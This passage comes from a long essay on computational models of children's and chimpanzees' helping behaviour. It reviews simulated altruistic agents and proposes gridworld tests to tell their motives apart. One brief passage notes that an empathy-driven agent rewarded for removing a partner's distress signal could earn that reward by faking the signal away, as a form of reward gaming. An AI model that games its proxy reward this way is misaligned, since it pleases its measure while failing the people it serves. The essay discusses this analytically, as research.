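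The recovery also requires the agent to keep helping. If the toy trumpet is worth 0.3, the agent that looks ahead will stay with the trumpet on the first trial. It then never experiences helping without a cube, so its expectation doesn't fall and it may never help again. This could explain why the two rewarded toddlers stopped helping completely, although two children could have stopped for many other reasons.

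### Published models of the effect

*Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, 2025) points out that psychologists who study motivation make little use of computational models. One computational model, presented in *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards* (Boedecker, Lampe and Riedmiller, 2013), reproduces the undermining effect and explains it without appealing to disappointment.

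Their agent has two ways of choosing what to do. A goal-directed system builds a model of what each action leads to and plans with it, which is slow. A habit system remembers only which actions have paid off, which is fast but inflexible. The agent plans when planning seems likely to improve its choice by enough to justify the time. Its intrinsic reward is for learning something new:

I = ι × Σ|Δμ|

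Here Δμ is the change in the agent's estimate of how likely an action is to lead to a particular result, and the sum runs over all possible results. The factor ι brings this reward up to the scale of the external rewards. Only the goal-directed system receives this reward.

The agent acts in a simulated playroom with a box that starts music, a box that stops it, a light switch and a toy monkey that does nothing. Every action brings a small penalty and doing nothing brings a small reward, so an agent with nothing left to learn becomes idle. Boedecker and colleagues rewarded some agents for getting the music on and the light off, then stopped rewarding this after either 50 or 200 rounds. When the reward stopped after 50 rounds, these agents became far less active than agents that had never had an external reward.

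The habit system had caused this by driving the agent straight to the goal every time, so the agent had learned all it could along one route and explored little else. When the reward disappeared, the goal-directed system took over again, but the agent had nothing new to learn nearby. The result depends partly on a modelling choice, because the drop is much smaller if the agent also plans routes to places where it expects to learn something.

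This is an undermining effect in a room with nobody to help, so the effect is not a sign of a drive to help in particular. It is not a very convincing explanation of the toddlers' behaviour, though, because every child in the 2008 experiment had to help five times before the test. The rewarded children therefore had no more opportunity than the others to exhaust their curiosity about fetching markers.

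A reward function closer to i − λr̄ appears in work on happiness. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, in *The pursuit of happiness*, gave agents the reward

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

where r is the reward from the task, Q is the agent's own estimate of how good the act is, and ρ is a fixed level the agent aspires to. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ lie between 0 and 1. If they are 0.4, 0.6 and 0, the formula reduces to r − 0.6Q, which looks almost the same as the expectation term above.

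But an agent with this reward would not show the undermining effect in the helping task. In the test phase, both groups get the same r, and each update brings their Q values closer together without reversing their order. Q is both the agent's expectation and its reason for acting, whereas an agent that acts on disappointment has to remember the reward it expected separately from how much it values the act.

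Dubey and colleagues wanted to know why people compare what they have with what they expected or hoped for, when it often makes them unhappy. They were not trying to model undermining. In the simplest of their simulated worlds, agents that compared every reward with a well-chosen aspiration level collected about 2,100 points on average, while agents that used the plain reward collected about 1,300. Places without food fell short of the aspiration level, so the comparing agents moved on and explored. Comparing rewards with prior expectations alone helped little in that world. So there may be good reasons to build comparisons into a learning agent, even one that has nothing to do with helping.

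### How long helping lasts without reward

A longer test would separate the agents better than looking for a drop in helping after five cubes. The success agent never stops helping for lack of payment, because the partner's success rewards it every time. The payment agent eventually stops, but slowly. At the low learning rate considered earlier (α = 0.02), a starting value of 0.5 would take about 100 unrewarded acts to fall to 0.07.

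The simple learning rule can't reproduce the extra persistence that Tennie and colleagues expect after occasional rewards. An agent rewarded one time in ten would end up with a V of about 0.1, which would then shrink as fast as any other value.

A slightly cleverer agent would estimate the probability that rewards for helping have stopped. If it starts with a probability of one in ten and helping used to be rewarded nine times in ten, a single unrewarded act raises that probability above one half. If helping used to be rewarded only one time in ten, it takes 21 unrewarded acts. Nine trials are therefore enough to test an agent with the first history but not one with the second.

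Even endless helping would not prove that the drive was built in. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, trained an agent to help by having a simulated caregiver reward it whenever another agent reached a goal. During training, the agent also learned to predict the caregiver's rewards, and once the caregiver had left, it used its own predictions as rewards:

U = R_e + P × R_s + (1 − P) × R_i

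R_e is the reward from the environment, R_s is the caregiver's reward, and R_i is the agent's prediction of R_s. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. The agent with R_i kept helping after the caregiver left, while an otherwise identical agent without R_i soon stopped.

Such a motive might not last in a brain. Byrnes argues in *Social drives 1* that people promptly unlearn a desire when it no longer predicts reward, because the brain never stops learning. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent doesn't unlearn its predictions this way because it trains them only on rewards received while the caregiver is present. If it also counted the caregiver's later silence as a reward of 0, its predictions would fall and its helping would fade. So a long unrewarded run can distinguish a built-in drive from a learned one only if learning continues throughout.

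### When help isn't needed or does harm

When the man throws the marker down on purpose, a success agent leaves it alone, because returning it would not help him reach any goal (g = 0). A payment agent brings it anyway if people used to reward it for fetching things whether or not anyone needed them.

At home, this condition probably doesn't hold. Suppose parents thank a child nine times in ten for bringing something they need, and one time in ten for bringing something they don't. A payment agent that can tell these situations apart will learn a value of about 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so it will fetch the dropped marker and ignore the thrown one, just like the success agent. Sensitivity to need therefore rules out an indiscriminate fetching habit, but not a habit learned from rewards that were more frequent when help was needed. The trainer of a simulated agent can prevent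 the second kind of habit by rewarding fetching equally often in both situations.

A GO/NO-GO design goes further, because the same act helps the partner in one group and harms it in the other. Take a success agent with i = 0.5 and no learned value for pulling the peg. In the GO group, after 16 useful pulls, one for each trial the chimpanzees had, pulling is worth 0.49 to the agent. In the NO-GO group, pulling brings it nothing and leaving the peg alone lets the partner eat, so the agent learns not to pull. The payment agent and the attraction agent should each behave the same way in both groups, as long as payment and the partner's activity don't differ between them.

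The chimpanzees' interest in the peg faded in both groups, which matches none of the four agents exactly. The attraction agent comes closest, but m would have to shrink as the peg became familiar for it to match. The approval agent passes the test as easily as the success agent if the partner looks pleased when it can eat and annoyed when it can't. An experiment can separate these two agents only if the partner can't tell who moved the peg and nobody else is watching.

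Hiding the helper is a weaker control than it seems. Byrnes thinks people can feel Approval Reward just by imagining that someone approves, so an agent built this way might help even when no one can see it. It would still behave differently from the success agent if the partner needed something that onlookers would disapprove of, but that situation is hard to set up for a toddler.

### Making the reward worthless

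Psychologists can also find out what an animal is working for by making one reward worthless and seeing which behaviour stops, a method called outcome devaluation. In a typical experiment described in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, a rat learns to press a lever for food pellets and pull a chain for sugar water. The experimenters then let it have as much as it wants of one of these, say the pellets. If the rat was pressing the lever to get pellets, it should now prefer the chain.

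The rat gets neither reward during the test, because otherwise it could try the lever, find the pellets unappealing and learn to stop. A rat that switches to the chain straight away must have remembered which reward each action produced.

*Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* explains how researchers also use the method with infants. The infant first learns that two actions have different effects. The experimenters then make one effect less attractive, and finally let the infant choose between the actions while neither produces its effect. An infant who chooses the action that had produced the more attractive effect seems to be acting to get that effect.

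Researchers could devalue two outcomes of helping. The first is the helper's own reward. If they let the agent play with cubes before the test until it stopped taking them, the payment agent should then help less, while the success agent should help as much as before. The second is the partner's goal. If the agent learns that its partner is already full, another peanut no longer counts as a success, so the success agent should help less. The payment agent should help as much as before if it still expects a cube. Each test should reduce helping in a different agent, so the pair is more informative than the drop after five cubes.

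A related method, contingency degradation, leaves the reward attractive but stops it from depending on the act. The child would get cubes whether she helped or not. A payment agent would then have no reason to leave its toy, but a success agent would still have one, since the partner can't reach the marker without help.

These methods work only if the agent can predict what its actions lead to. The payment agent in the 2008 example stores only the number V, without recording what earned it. Playing with cubes until it has had enough would leave V unchanged, so it would keep helping, as if cubes had never motivated it. Such agents, called model-free, adjust to an outcome's loss of value only after experiencing that outcome again. A model-based agent can adjust at once because it predicts the outcome and then evaluates it.

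Long practice causes the same problem in agents that use both methods. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes how animals respond to devaluation after moderate training but not after extensive training. Several simulated agents reproduce this pattern. In a simple lever task, Boedecker and colleagues' agent adapted more quickly when the food lost its value after 20 rounds of training than after 200. The agents in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* changed their behaviour significantly after 40,000 or 80,000 steps of training, but became more habitual the more they trained. A two-year-old who has been handing things to adults for a year may therefore keep doing so after any devaluation, whatever her original reason.

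The devaluation also has to work. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) warns that if the outcome keeps some of its value, researchers will mistake deliberate actions for habits. In a helping experiment, the same mistake would make a payment agent look like an altruist. Researchers should therefore check that the agent refuses free cubes and stops doing some other action it has learned to do for cubes. If it still does the other action, its continued helping is not evidence of altruism.

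### Which designs separate the agents

The table assumes that the agents know the results of their actions, can look ahead and have had a fair chance to learn. It leaves out the expectation term, which could produce a drop in helping after cubes in any agent that also valued the cubes. An agent that had fully internalised a caregiver's reward for other people's success would match the success agent in every row. These designs can identify what an agent now finds rewarding, but researchers need the agent's reward history to find out whether that reward was built in.

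| Design | Payment agent | Success agent | Attraction agent | Approval agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cubes, then none | Helps more than unpaid agents until the value fades | Cubes make no difference | Cubes make no difference | Cubes make no difference |
| A long run without payment or thanks | Stops, but slowly if past rewards were irregular | Continues | Continues while the partner handles the object | Stops, unless imagined approval is enough |
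| Marker thrown away on purpose | Brings it, unless past payment depended on need | Leaves it | Goes to it if the man is just as busy with it | Leaves it, unless returning it earns thanks |
| The act blocks the partner | Acts as often as before | Stops | Acts as often if the partner is equally active | Stops if anyone shows displeasure |
| Cubes lose their value | Helps less | No change | No change | No change |
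| Cubes come with or without helping | Helps less | No change | No change | No change |
| The partner no longer wants the outcome | No change if it still expects payment | Helps less | No change if the partner is just as active | Helps less if it expects no thanks |
| Nobody can tell who helped | No change if payment still comes | No change | No change if the partner is just as active | Helps less, unless imagined approval is enough |

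## How have researchers built helping into simulated agents?

The success agent earns a reward whenever its partner reaches a goal. This reward is easy to write as a formula, but in most environments a program cannot directly detect what the partner's goal is or whether the partner has reached it. Researchers have therefore rewarded agents for something easier to measure, such as how many options the partner has or how distressed the partner looks. These substitutes often produce helping, but some also produce neglect or interference.

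### Smashing a vat to free someone

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, built an agent that uses its own experience to imagine how its actions would affect someone else. The setting comes from a Chinese story about Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in. On a small grid, the agent earns 1 point for reaching a target and loses 0.01 for each step. It can smash any vat next to it, but if it walks into one, it is stuck until the run ends. It earns no points for rescuing a person from a vat or for leaving empty vats intact.

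The agent also learns to score each position under several imaginary reward functions, which assign random points between 0 and 1. These scores reflect how many options a position offers, even though they are unrelated to any real task. The highest of k random numbers averages k/(k + 1), so an agent with one option can expect 0.5 and an agent with nine can expect 0.9. Being stuck in a vat therefore gets a low score, whatever the agent's goal.

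To judge an act, the agent puts itself in the other person's position and compares the scores with what they would be if it did nothing. Its full reward is

R = (R_env − αR_nse + βR_emp) / ((α + β)/2)

where R_env is the points from its own task, R_emp is the average improvement in the other person's scores, and R_nse is the average loss in its own scores, which serves as a penalty for lasting damage. The weights α and β set how much the last two matter. The table shows what happened when the researchers removed parts of this reward.

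| Layout and outcome | Own task only | Own task and damage penalty | Own task and empathy | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty vat in the way: vat left intact | 3.8% | 99.5% | 0.7% | 99.2% |
| Person in a vat in the way: person rescued | 98.7% | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Person in a vat off to the side: person rescued | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

In the second layout, an agent with no interest in anyone rescued the person nearly every time, because the vat blocked its path. This is the by-product problem from the chimpanzee experiments, and moving the vat to the side solves it.

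The empty vat is a control condition. The full agent passes, but the agent with empathy and no damage penalty fails because it smashes the empty vat as a shortcut. A psychologist who saw only the first two layouts would conclude that this agent liked smashing vats, although it would make a detour to save someone.

Tong and colleagues also emphasise a layout in which the agent takes a longer route to avoid breaking a second, empty vat. But the agent without the damage penalty left about as many vats intact in that layout (56 per cent, against 52 per cent for the full agent), so the penalty doesn't seem to be why the agent takes the longer route.

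The researchers built in the reward formula, and the agent learned from experience how bad it is to be stuck. The agent doesn't need to know what the other person wants, but it has to assume that vats affect them both the same way.

### Keeping someone's options open

*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) describes an earlier helper that had no task of its own and earned rewards only for increasing the choice available to another agent, the "leader". In the simplest version, choice is the number of states the leader can reach within n steps. The reasoning is that more options are useful for most goals, so a helper can do some good without knowing the leader's goal.

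In one environment, the leader wanted an apple behind a door, which stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. In another, the apple lay in a dead end, and the helper only had to keep out of the way. When the helper looked 12 steps ahead and gave later rewards enough weight, it opened the door and stayed clear of the dead end. When it looked only a short way ahead, the same reward could lead it to block the entrance to the dead end, since a dead end offers few options, and this kept the leader from the apple.

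For larger environments, the researchers used a measure that was easier to compute, the entropy (unpredictability) of the leader's next move. Four equally likely moves give an entropy of 2 bits, while a leader that is 97 per cent likely to make one particular move has an entropy of about 0.24 bits. This is an odd measure of how well the leader is doing, because a leader standing next to an apple has one clearly best move and so scores low. It still worked in a foraging game in which two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The helper did about as well as one that received the leader's own reward.

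The helper didn't know the leader's goal, but the researchers calculated the helper's reward from the actual probabilities of the leader's next moves. A toddler watching a stranger doesn't have that information. A helper that counts reachable states would also probably fail the thrown-marker test, because a man has more options with a marker in reach, so the helper would bring it back whether he wanted it or not.

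### Sharing a partner's hunger

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, gave agents a simple body with an energy level to maintain. Each agent has a drive, D, which grows as its energy moves away from the desired level, and its reward is the reduction in that drive:

r = β(D_now − D_next)

To make an agent care about its partner, the researchers added the partner's drive to its own at half weight:

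D = D_self + 0.5 × D_partner

In the first environment, one agent controls the food and can either eat or pass food to a partner who has no other source. Both agents get hungry at random. The drive is about 3.00 for a hungry agent and 0.05 for a fed one, so eating when hungry lowers D by 2.95 and feeding a hungry partner lowers it by about 1.47. An agent with this reward should feed itself first and its partner second. It also can't increase its total reward by letting the partner go hungry and then feeding it, because the reward it loses when the partner gets hungry cancels the reward it gains from feeding it.

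Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the agent, with 20 runs each. An agent with no coupling rarely passed food, even when it could see its partner's energy level. An agent with coupling kept itself and its partner alive. It passed food often and indiscriminately if it couldn't see the partner's energy level, but was more likely to pass food when the partner was hungry if it could.

Observation alone fails partly because of the reward formula. Gains and losses in drive nearly cancel over a long life, so the agent earns little extra reward by surviving longer. The episode ends when either agent stays hungry for ten steps, so an agent that earned a point for every step would have had a selfish reason to feed its partner.

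In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), the same researchers no longer showed the agent its partner's energy level. The agent instead saw an "expression", five numbers that a fixed network produced from that level. Both agents had the same network, so the agent could learn to read its own expressions and then read its partner's the same way. The agent also had to carry the food across a small grid. The table shows how many steps the pair survived on average.

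| | Agent learns to read expressions | Agent reads expressions with a random, untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the expression, no coupling | 356 | 368 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625 | 1,125 |

A partner that started at the ideal level of 0 and never ate would reach the fatal level of −1 in about 333 steps (1/0.003), so the agents without coupling gave practically no help. Surprisingly, coupling prolonged survival even when the agent read expressions with a random network, and Yoshida and Man don't yet have an explanation. Perhaps some random networks happened to produce a signal that improved whenever the partner ate, which would fit the wide variation in the results of these runs.

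Here, the coupling is built in, and the agent learns to read expressions and relieve hunger. It doesn't need to know its partner's goal, but it can help only with needs it shares, so it couldn't help a partner who wanted a marker.

### Rescue and the strength of empathy

A group in Beijing has built agents that learn from their own pain to recognise pain in others. *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* (Feng, Zeng and Lu, 2022) describes an agent that explores a grid until it hits a dangerous object, which damages its movement. It then goes left when it tries to go right, and the mismatch between its predicted and actual positions triggers pain and turns it red. A simulated network of neurons learns to link red with pain, so the agent later feels pain when it sees a red partner. When it accidentally touches a switch that frees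 the partner, the partner turns green, and the relief of the shared pain rewards the agent. The agent then learns the quickest way to the switch.

This agent had no goal that competed with helping. In *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave an agent its own goal, worth 10 points, and a penalty of 1 point per step. The agent's reward was the sum of its own points and an empathic reward, which was 30 times the difference between the actual and expected activity of simulated dopamine neurons. Distress suppresses this activity and relief restores it. The researchers varied the agent's empathy by inhibiting some of its emotion neurons.

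With 95 per cent of full empathy, the agent came to rescue its partner in every episode. At 70 per cent it helped in five to nine episodes out of ten, and at 45 per cent in three to six, mainly when the detour was short. At 20 per cent or less it never helped. By the published figures, helping began when the empathic reward reached about 9 points, close to the 10 points for the agent's own goal. An agent with a weak built-in drive can therefore behave exactly like one with none, so a failure to help doesn't show whether a simulated agent or a chimpanzee lacks the drive or has only a weak one.

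Zhao and colleagues also ran what was in effect a control condition, in which the partner sometimes turned red when it was safe. Over ten trials, the agent made 124 real rescues and 63 useless ones, and reached its own goal only four times. It was rewarded for making the red colour go away, so painting its partner green would presumably have earned the same reward. When the researchers had it check whether the partner's surroundings were actually dangerous, the useless rescues stopped. They acknowledge that this deception was easy to detect.

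Their second test, a game in which three agents can clear ten snowdrifts, is less convincing. Clearing a drift gives every agent 6 points and takes 4 from the one that clears it, so even a selfish agent gains 2 points by clearing one. Agents with full empathy cleared about 8.5 drifts and those with none cleared 0.3. But a standard learning agent with no empathy cleared 4.3, so selfishness alone can't explain why the zero-empathy agents did so badly.

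Researchers can also look inside such agents for the source of their helping. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) examines a small network in which the unit that feeds the "help" action combines signals that respond similarly to the agent's own distress and its partner's with signals that distinguish between the two. Switching that unit off would be a good test of whether it causes the helping.

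### Letting the reward evolve

These researchers all wrote concern for others into the reward themselves. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) let it evolve instead, which is closer to how an innate drive would arise. In one of their games, Cleanup, five agents earn rewards for collecting apples but not for cleaning a polluted water supply. The apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean the water.

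Each agent's reward was its own apples plus the output of a tiny neural network, whose inputs were every agent's recent rewards. The weight of past rewards halved about every 27 steps. Agents learned their behaviour within episodes, while the network's settings changed more slowly, through mutation and selection.

At first, each agent had its own reward network, and selection favoured agents that did well individually. Randomly grouped agents then did no better in the game Cleanup than agents without such a network, whose total reward fell to about zero. The solution was to give all five agents in a game the same reward network and select that network by the group's total reward. These agents did about as well as agents with a hand-designed dislike of inequality. Wang and colleagues interpret the network that evolved for Cleanup as simply making other agents' rewards rewarding.

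This helper doesn't need to know the others' goals, but it has perfect knowledge of their rewards. Its behaviour comes partly from an inherited motive and partly from learned behaviour that successful agents passed on. To test the motive alone, researchers could give the evolved reward network to agents that have learned nothing yet. They should also keep the cleaner away from the apples, since an agent may clean only so that it can eat later.

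More recent work addresses the risk that others will exploit a helpful agent. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024), agents give each other gifts, and how much they give depends on the relationships they have learned.

### Helping without caring about anyone

Baraglia, Nagai and Asada (2014), in *Prediction Error Minimization for Emergence of Altruistic Behavior*, modelled the toddler experiments without rewarding the agent for the other's success. They suggest that infants help because an unfinished action violates their expectations, and completing it removes the prediction error. This closely resembles goal slippage, in which a child adopts the adult's goal.

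Their system watches complete actions, such as taking a ball and putting it in a box, and records which step usually follows which. When a person gets stuck, the prediction error grows:

PE = P × (1 − e^(−O)) × (1 − e^(T − t))

P is the probability of the expected next step, O is how many times the system has seen that step, T is how long the current step usually takes, and t is how long it has taken so far. The error stays at zero until t exceeds T. Once the error passes 0.6, the system performs the expected step itself. If it has seen the step four times and P is 1, it acts after a delay of about 0.9 seconds. When P is 0.7 it waits about 2.1 seconds, and when P is 0.5 it never acts.

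The percentages in the paper correspond to tests with 42 failed actions. With the most training, the system acted in 23 cases but helped in only eight. In 12 of the other 15, the expected step wasn't what the person needed. For example, someone who can't reach a ball would normally grasp it next, but a helper who grasps the ball has not yet handed it over. In *State Prediction for Development of Helping Behavior in Robots* (2015), the same researchers switched to predicting states. This could solve the problem, because any act that gets the ball into the person's hand would then work. *Affordance-based altruistic robotic architecture for human–robot collaboration* later applied a similar idea to a humanoid robot.

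The 2014 system learns what usually happens next, so it only needs to predict the other's goal, not care about it. If a person stopped halfway because she had changed her mind, the system would still finish the task for her.

### Would these agents pass the toddler and chimpanzee tests?

None of these experiments included a phase in which researchers paid an agent for helping and then stopped, or a GO/NO-GO reversal. The closest to the first is Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, in which a caregiver rewarded helping and then left. For the reversal, the reward functions allow some predictions:

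| Agent | What it has to know about the other | Nearest thing to a control condition | If the same act blocked the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Its position | Empty vats, which the full agent leaves intact | Should stop |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues | The states it can reach or its likely moves | The dead end, where the helper only has to stay away | Should stop if it looks far enough ahead |
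| Yoshida and Man | Its energy or expression | A partner that isn't hungry | Should stop |
| Zhao and colleagues | Its outward signs of distress | Feigned distress, which fools the agent unless it checks the surroundings | Should stop if the partner shows distress |
| Wang and colleagues | Its recent rewards | None | Should stop cleaning, but so would a selfish agent |
| Baraglia and colleagues | Its expected next step | None | Would continue, since it doesn't evaluate the effect on the partner |

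The claim that the agent should stop assumes that it can learn what the reversed act does. The agent that smashes vats, for instance, would need experience of an act that makes someone's position worse.

These agents, like the simple agents with a fixed drive, should help no less after getting five cubes than agents that never got any. Zhao and colleagues' agent compares its dopamine activity with an expected level, which could in principle make it help less, but only shared emotion affects that level, so cubes would not raise it. The prediction-error system has no reward, so cubes would make no difference to it.

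## How would the experiments be run on a simulated agent, and what would count as passing?

None of these agents has gone through the full set of toddler and chimpanzee tests, but researchers increasingly give AI systems tasks from animal and child psychology. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, warn that a badly designed task can hide an ability or make one appear where there is none. Dogs, for example, seemed unable to keep track of hidden objects until researchers realised that the container used to move the reward was distracting them. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to cues his owner unknowingly gave.

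In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) draw a similar lesson from attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. Those researchers relied on anecdotes and rarely considered other explanations for the signs their animals made. When the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee Nim, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues want tests of AI systems to have control conditions and an explicit null hypothesis, a more ordinary explanation that the test could confirm. Each test of helping should therefore come with the rival explanation it is meant to exclude.

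### One room and six tests

The toddler experiments translate fairly easily into a gridworld, a simulated room made of squares. Suppose a counter cuts off the top row of the room, and a scripted partner behind it paints that row square by square with a marker. The agent moves around the rest of the room and can pick things up and pass them over the counter. The partner drops the marker on the agent's side, moves to the square in its row nearest the marker, and bumps against the counter. The agent sees all this, but the program never gives it the partner's goal.

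Suppose each action costs the agent 0.01 points, and returning the marker takes ten actions. The agent has the success agent's reward function, so it earns 0.5 when the partner can go on painting. Its choices are slightly random, and its chance of helping is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−n/0.1))

where n is what it gains by helping minus what helping costs. Here n is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the agent helps in 98 per cent of trials. (These numbers are again illustrative.)

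| Test | What happens in the room | What researchers measure | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | A partner the agent has never met drops the marker and bumps against the counter | How often and how soon the agent returns it, compared with an empty room | The agent moves objects around anyway, or serves only partners it knows |
| No need | The partner finishes its row, throws the marker away and taps a bell on the counter | The drop in returns compared with the reaching test | A habit of fetching, or attraction to a busy partner |
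| Reward by reaching | The partner reaches or doesn't, and holds up a cube or doesn't | The separate effects of the reach and the cube | The agent helps for the payment on offer |
| Effort and a rival activity | The marker lies behind a wall, and a toy elsewhere earns points | The distance at which the agent stops helping | The agent has nothing better to do |
| Reward, then withdrawal | Five acts of helping earn a cube, thanks or nothing, and then all rewards stop | Helping over several hundred further trials | Only the experiment's own payments keep the agent helping |
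| GO/NO-GO | Pressing a switch gives one group's partner access to the marker and denies it to the other's | The difference in presses between the groups | The agent likes pressing switches, or reacts to the partner's activity |

The bell keeps the partner equally busy and equally close to the marker whether or not it needs help. The original marker task with toddlers lacked this control.

Recording when the agent helps in the reaching test would show whether it waits to be asked. In each trial of Warneken and colleagues' 2007 experiment, the adult attended to the object for 30 seconds, then also called the subject by name for another 30. Children gave 77 per cent of their help in the first 30 seconds, but chimpanzees only 47 per cent. A simulated partner could similarly ignore the agent for 15 steps and then turn towards it.

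The reward test works badly if the agent already helps nearly every time. Suppose the agent has a drive to help but also values a cube at 0.1. Offering a cube raises its helping rate only from 98 to 99 per cent, so the cube seems not to matter. If the researchers first make the task hard enough that the agent helps half the time, the same cube raises the rate to 73 per cent.

If a toy earns the agent 0.02 points per step, each action spent on the marker loses it 0.03 points in effort and missed play. The agent then helps in 88 per cent of trials when helping takes ten actions, but in only 27 per cent when it takes 20. Helping breaks even at about 17 actions (0.5/0.03), so the effort test measures how strong the drive is. The researchers also need to check that the agent can get past the wall. In the 2007 experiments, researchers checked that the children would cross the obstacles for a toy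 and that the chimpanzees would climb up for a banana.

The GO/NO-GO test can avoid a flaw in the chimpanzee version, in which the box rattled in one group and was stuck in the other. A hatch in the counter could stay shut for the first 15 steps. In the GO group, it would then open only if the agent had pressed the switch, and in the NO-GO group, it would open unless the agent had pressed it. Until then, the agents in both groups would see exactly the same thing. Before the test, each agent should have learned what the switch does by using it to get points for itself.

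### What researchers can do only in a simulation

A simulation can log every reward the agent has ever received and what triggered it. The trigger matters because it can affect what goal the agent learns. In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, helping meant moving a boulder out of another agent's way. They point out that if the caregiver had rewarded moving the boulder instead of the other agent's success, the helper would have learned to treat moving boulders as the goal. It would have looked just as helpful, and the difference would have shown only when it met a boulder that was in nobody's way.

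An agent can still have a selfish incentive to help that doesn't appear in a log of rewards. In Yoshida and Man's experiments, for example, the episode ended early if the partner starved. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, removed this incentive by letting the episode continue after the partner's death.

Researchers can also raise an agent that nobody has ever rewarded for helping. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026), a set of tasks from developmental psychology for language models trained on the kind of language children hear, notes that such controlled-rearing experiments can be hard to do with children. The gridworld agent could learn to carry things by collecting points for itself, and could watch partners paint without being able to hand them anything. If it has a drive to help and plans ahead, it should return the marker on the first trial, because it can predict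 that the partner will then go on painting. But an agent with the same drive that relies on stored values would have no value stored for handing things over, and would have to hand something over by accident to learn one. Failing the first trial therefore doesn't prove that the drive is missing.

The most direct test is to remove the drive and see whether the helping stops. Sanyal's agent has a piece of food and a hungry partner, and its distress is its own shortage of energy plus the partner's shortage multiplied by a number λ. In a one-step version, it eats the food if λ is below about 0.91 and passes it on if λ is higher. The agent stopped helping when Sanyal cut the link between the partner's shortage and the agent's distress, or gave the agent a false signal of the partner's energy, but not after a sham operation that left the link intact. The rest of the agent was unchanged, so the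 link must have caused the helping.

This worked at once because Sanyal's agent plans every action afresh. In other agents, the result depends on when the drive is removed and whether the agent is still learning:

| When researchers remove the drive | Agent that plans ahead | Agent that relies on stored values |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | Helps only by accident | Helps only by accident |
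| After training, with learning switched off | Stops at once | Helps as before |
| After training, with learning switched on | Stops at once | Stops gradually |

The second agent learned everything it knew about helping through its drive, but a researcher who saw only the middle row might conclude that it never needed the drive.

Switching off an agent's learning shows how it behaves without learning from the test itself. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner used such a frozen agent as a baseline to measure how much another agent gained from further learning. But the withdrawal test requires learning, because an agent that can't learn never adjusts when the rewards stop. Language models have the same problem, since their weights (the numbers that store what they learned in training) normally stay fixed while people use them. If a model keeps helping for a thousand unrewarded trials, that is little evidence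 about its motive, although the model may still adapt to what happens within a conversation.

Researchers can save the agent after training and run a fresh copy through each condition. This prevents any carryover from one experiment to the next, which may have occurred with the 2007 subjects. It also solves the problem of dropouts in the 2008 experiment, because the groups are identical when the cubes first appear.

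### Matching the order or the percentages

Before testing an unknown agent, researchers should check that the tests can identify agents with known motives. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) did this kind of check for a visual task. It simulated three kinds of agent, with 81 parameter settings for one kind and 729 for another, and tested whether the analysis could recover what had been simulated. Each simulation used the same numbers of participants and trials as the real experiment. Researchers could run the four simple agents through the six tests in the same way. If somebody who sees only the results can't tell a payment agent from a success agent, testing a more complicated agent would be pointless.

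A simulated agent should not have to match the toddlers' percentages to pass, because its own percentage depends on how many points the toy earns. That number is arbitrary, since nobody knows how many points would represent a toy's value to a toddler. The gridworld agent helps in 88 per cent of trials when the toy is available, close to the 89 per cent in which unrewarded children helped in 2008. But it would help in 95 per cent of trials if the toy earned 0.01 points per step, and in 73 per cent if it earned 0.03.

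The ranking of conditions by how often the agent helps is more informative because it depends less on such choices. An agent should help more when the partner needs it, and press the switch more when this opens the hatch. Palminteri and Wyart, in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, recommend checking whether a model can generate the behavioural effect being studied, and treat this as an "absolute falsification criterion". An agent that returns thrown markers as often as dropped ones fails as a model of toddlers, even if its average rate of helping matches theirs.

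*Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (2025) describes how biologists use several patterns at once in this way. They run a simulation with many different settings and keep those that reproduce a set of observed patterns. This takes a lot of computation when there are many settings to vary. Reproducing exact figures would still require numerical fitting, but the data on helping aren't precise enough for that.

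With 12 children per group, each average from the 2008 experiment is uncertain by about 16 percentage points either way. An agent that helped in 40 per cent of trials after being rewarded with cubes would fit the toddlers' 53 per cent as well as one that helped in 65 per cent. An exact repeat of the experiment with another 36 toddlers could easily produce a gap between the unrewarded and rewarded groups of anywhere from about 4 to 68 points, compared with the original 36. It would be odd to require a simulated agent to match the original results more closely than a second group of toddlers would.

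Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, have developed a score that takes such uncertainty into account. It uses the probabilities that an effect is positive, negative or absent in humans (h) and in agents (a):

score = h₊a₊ + h₋a₋ + h₀a₀

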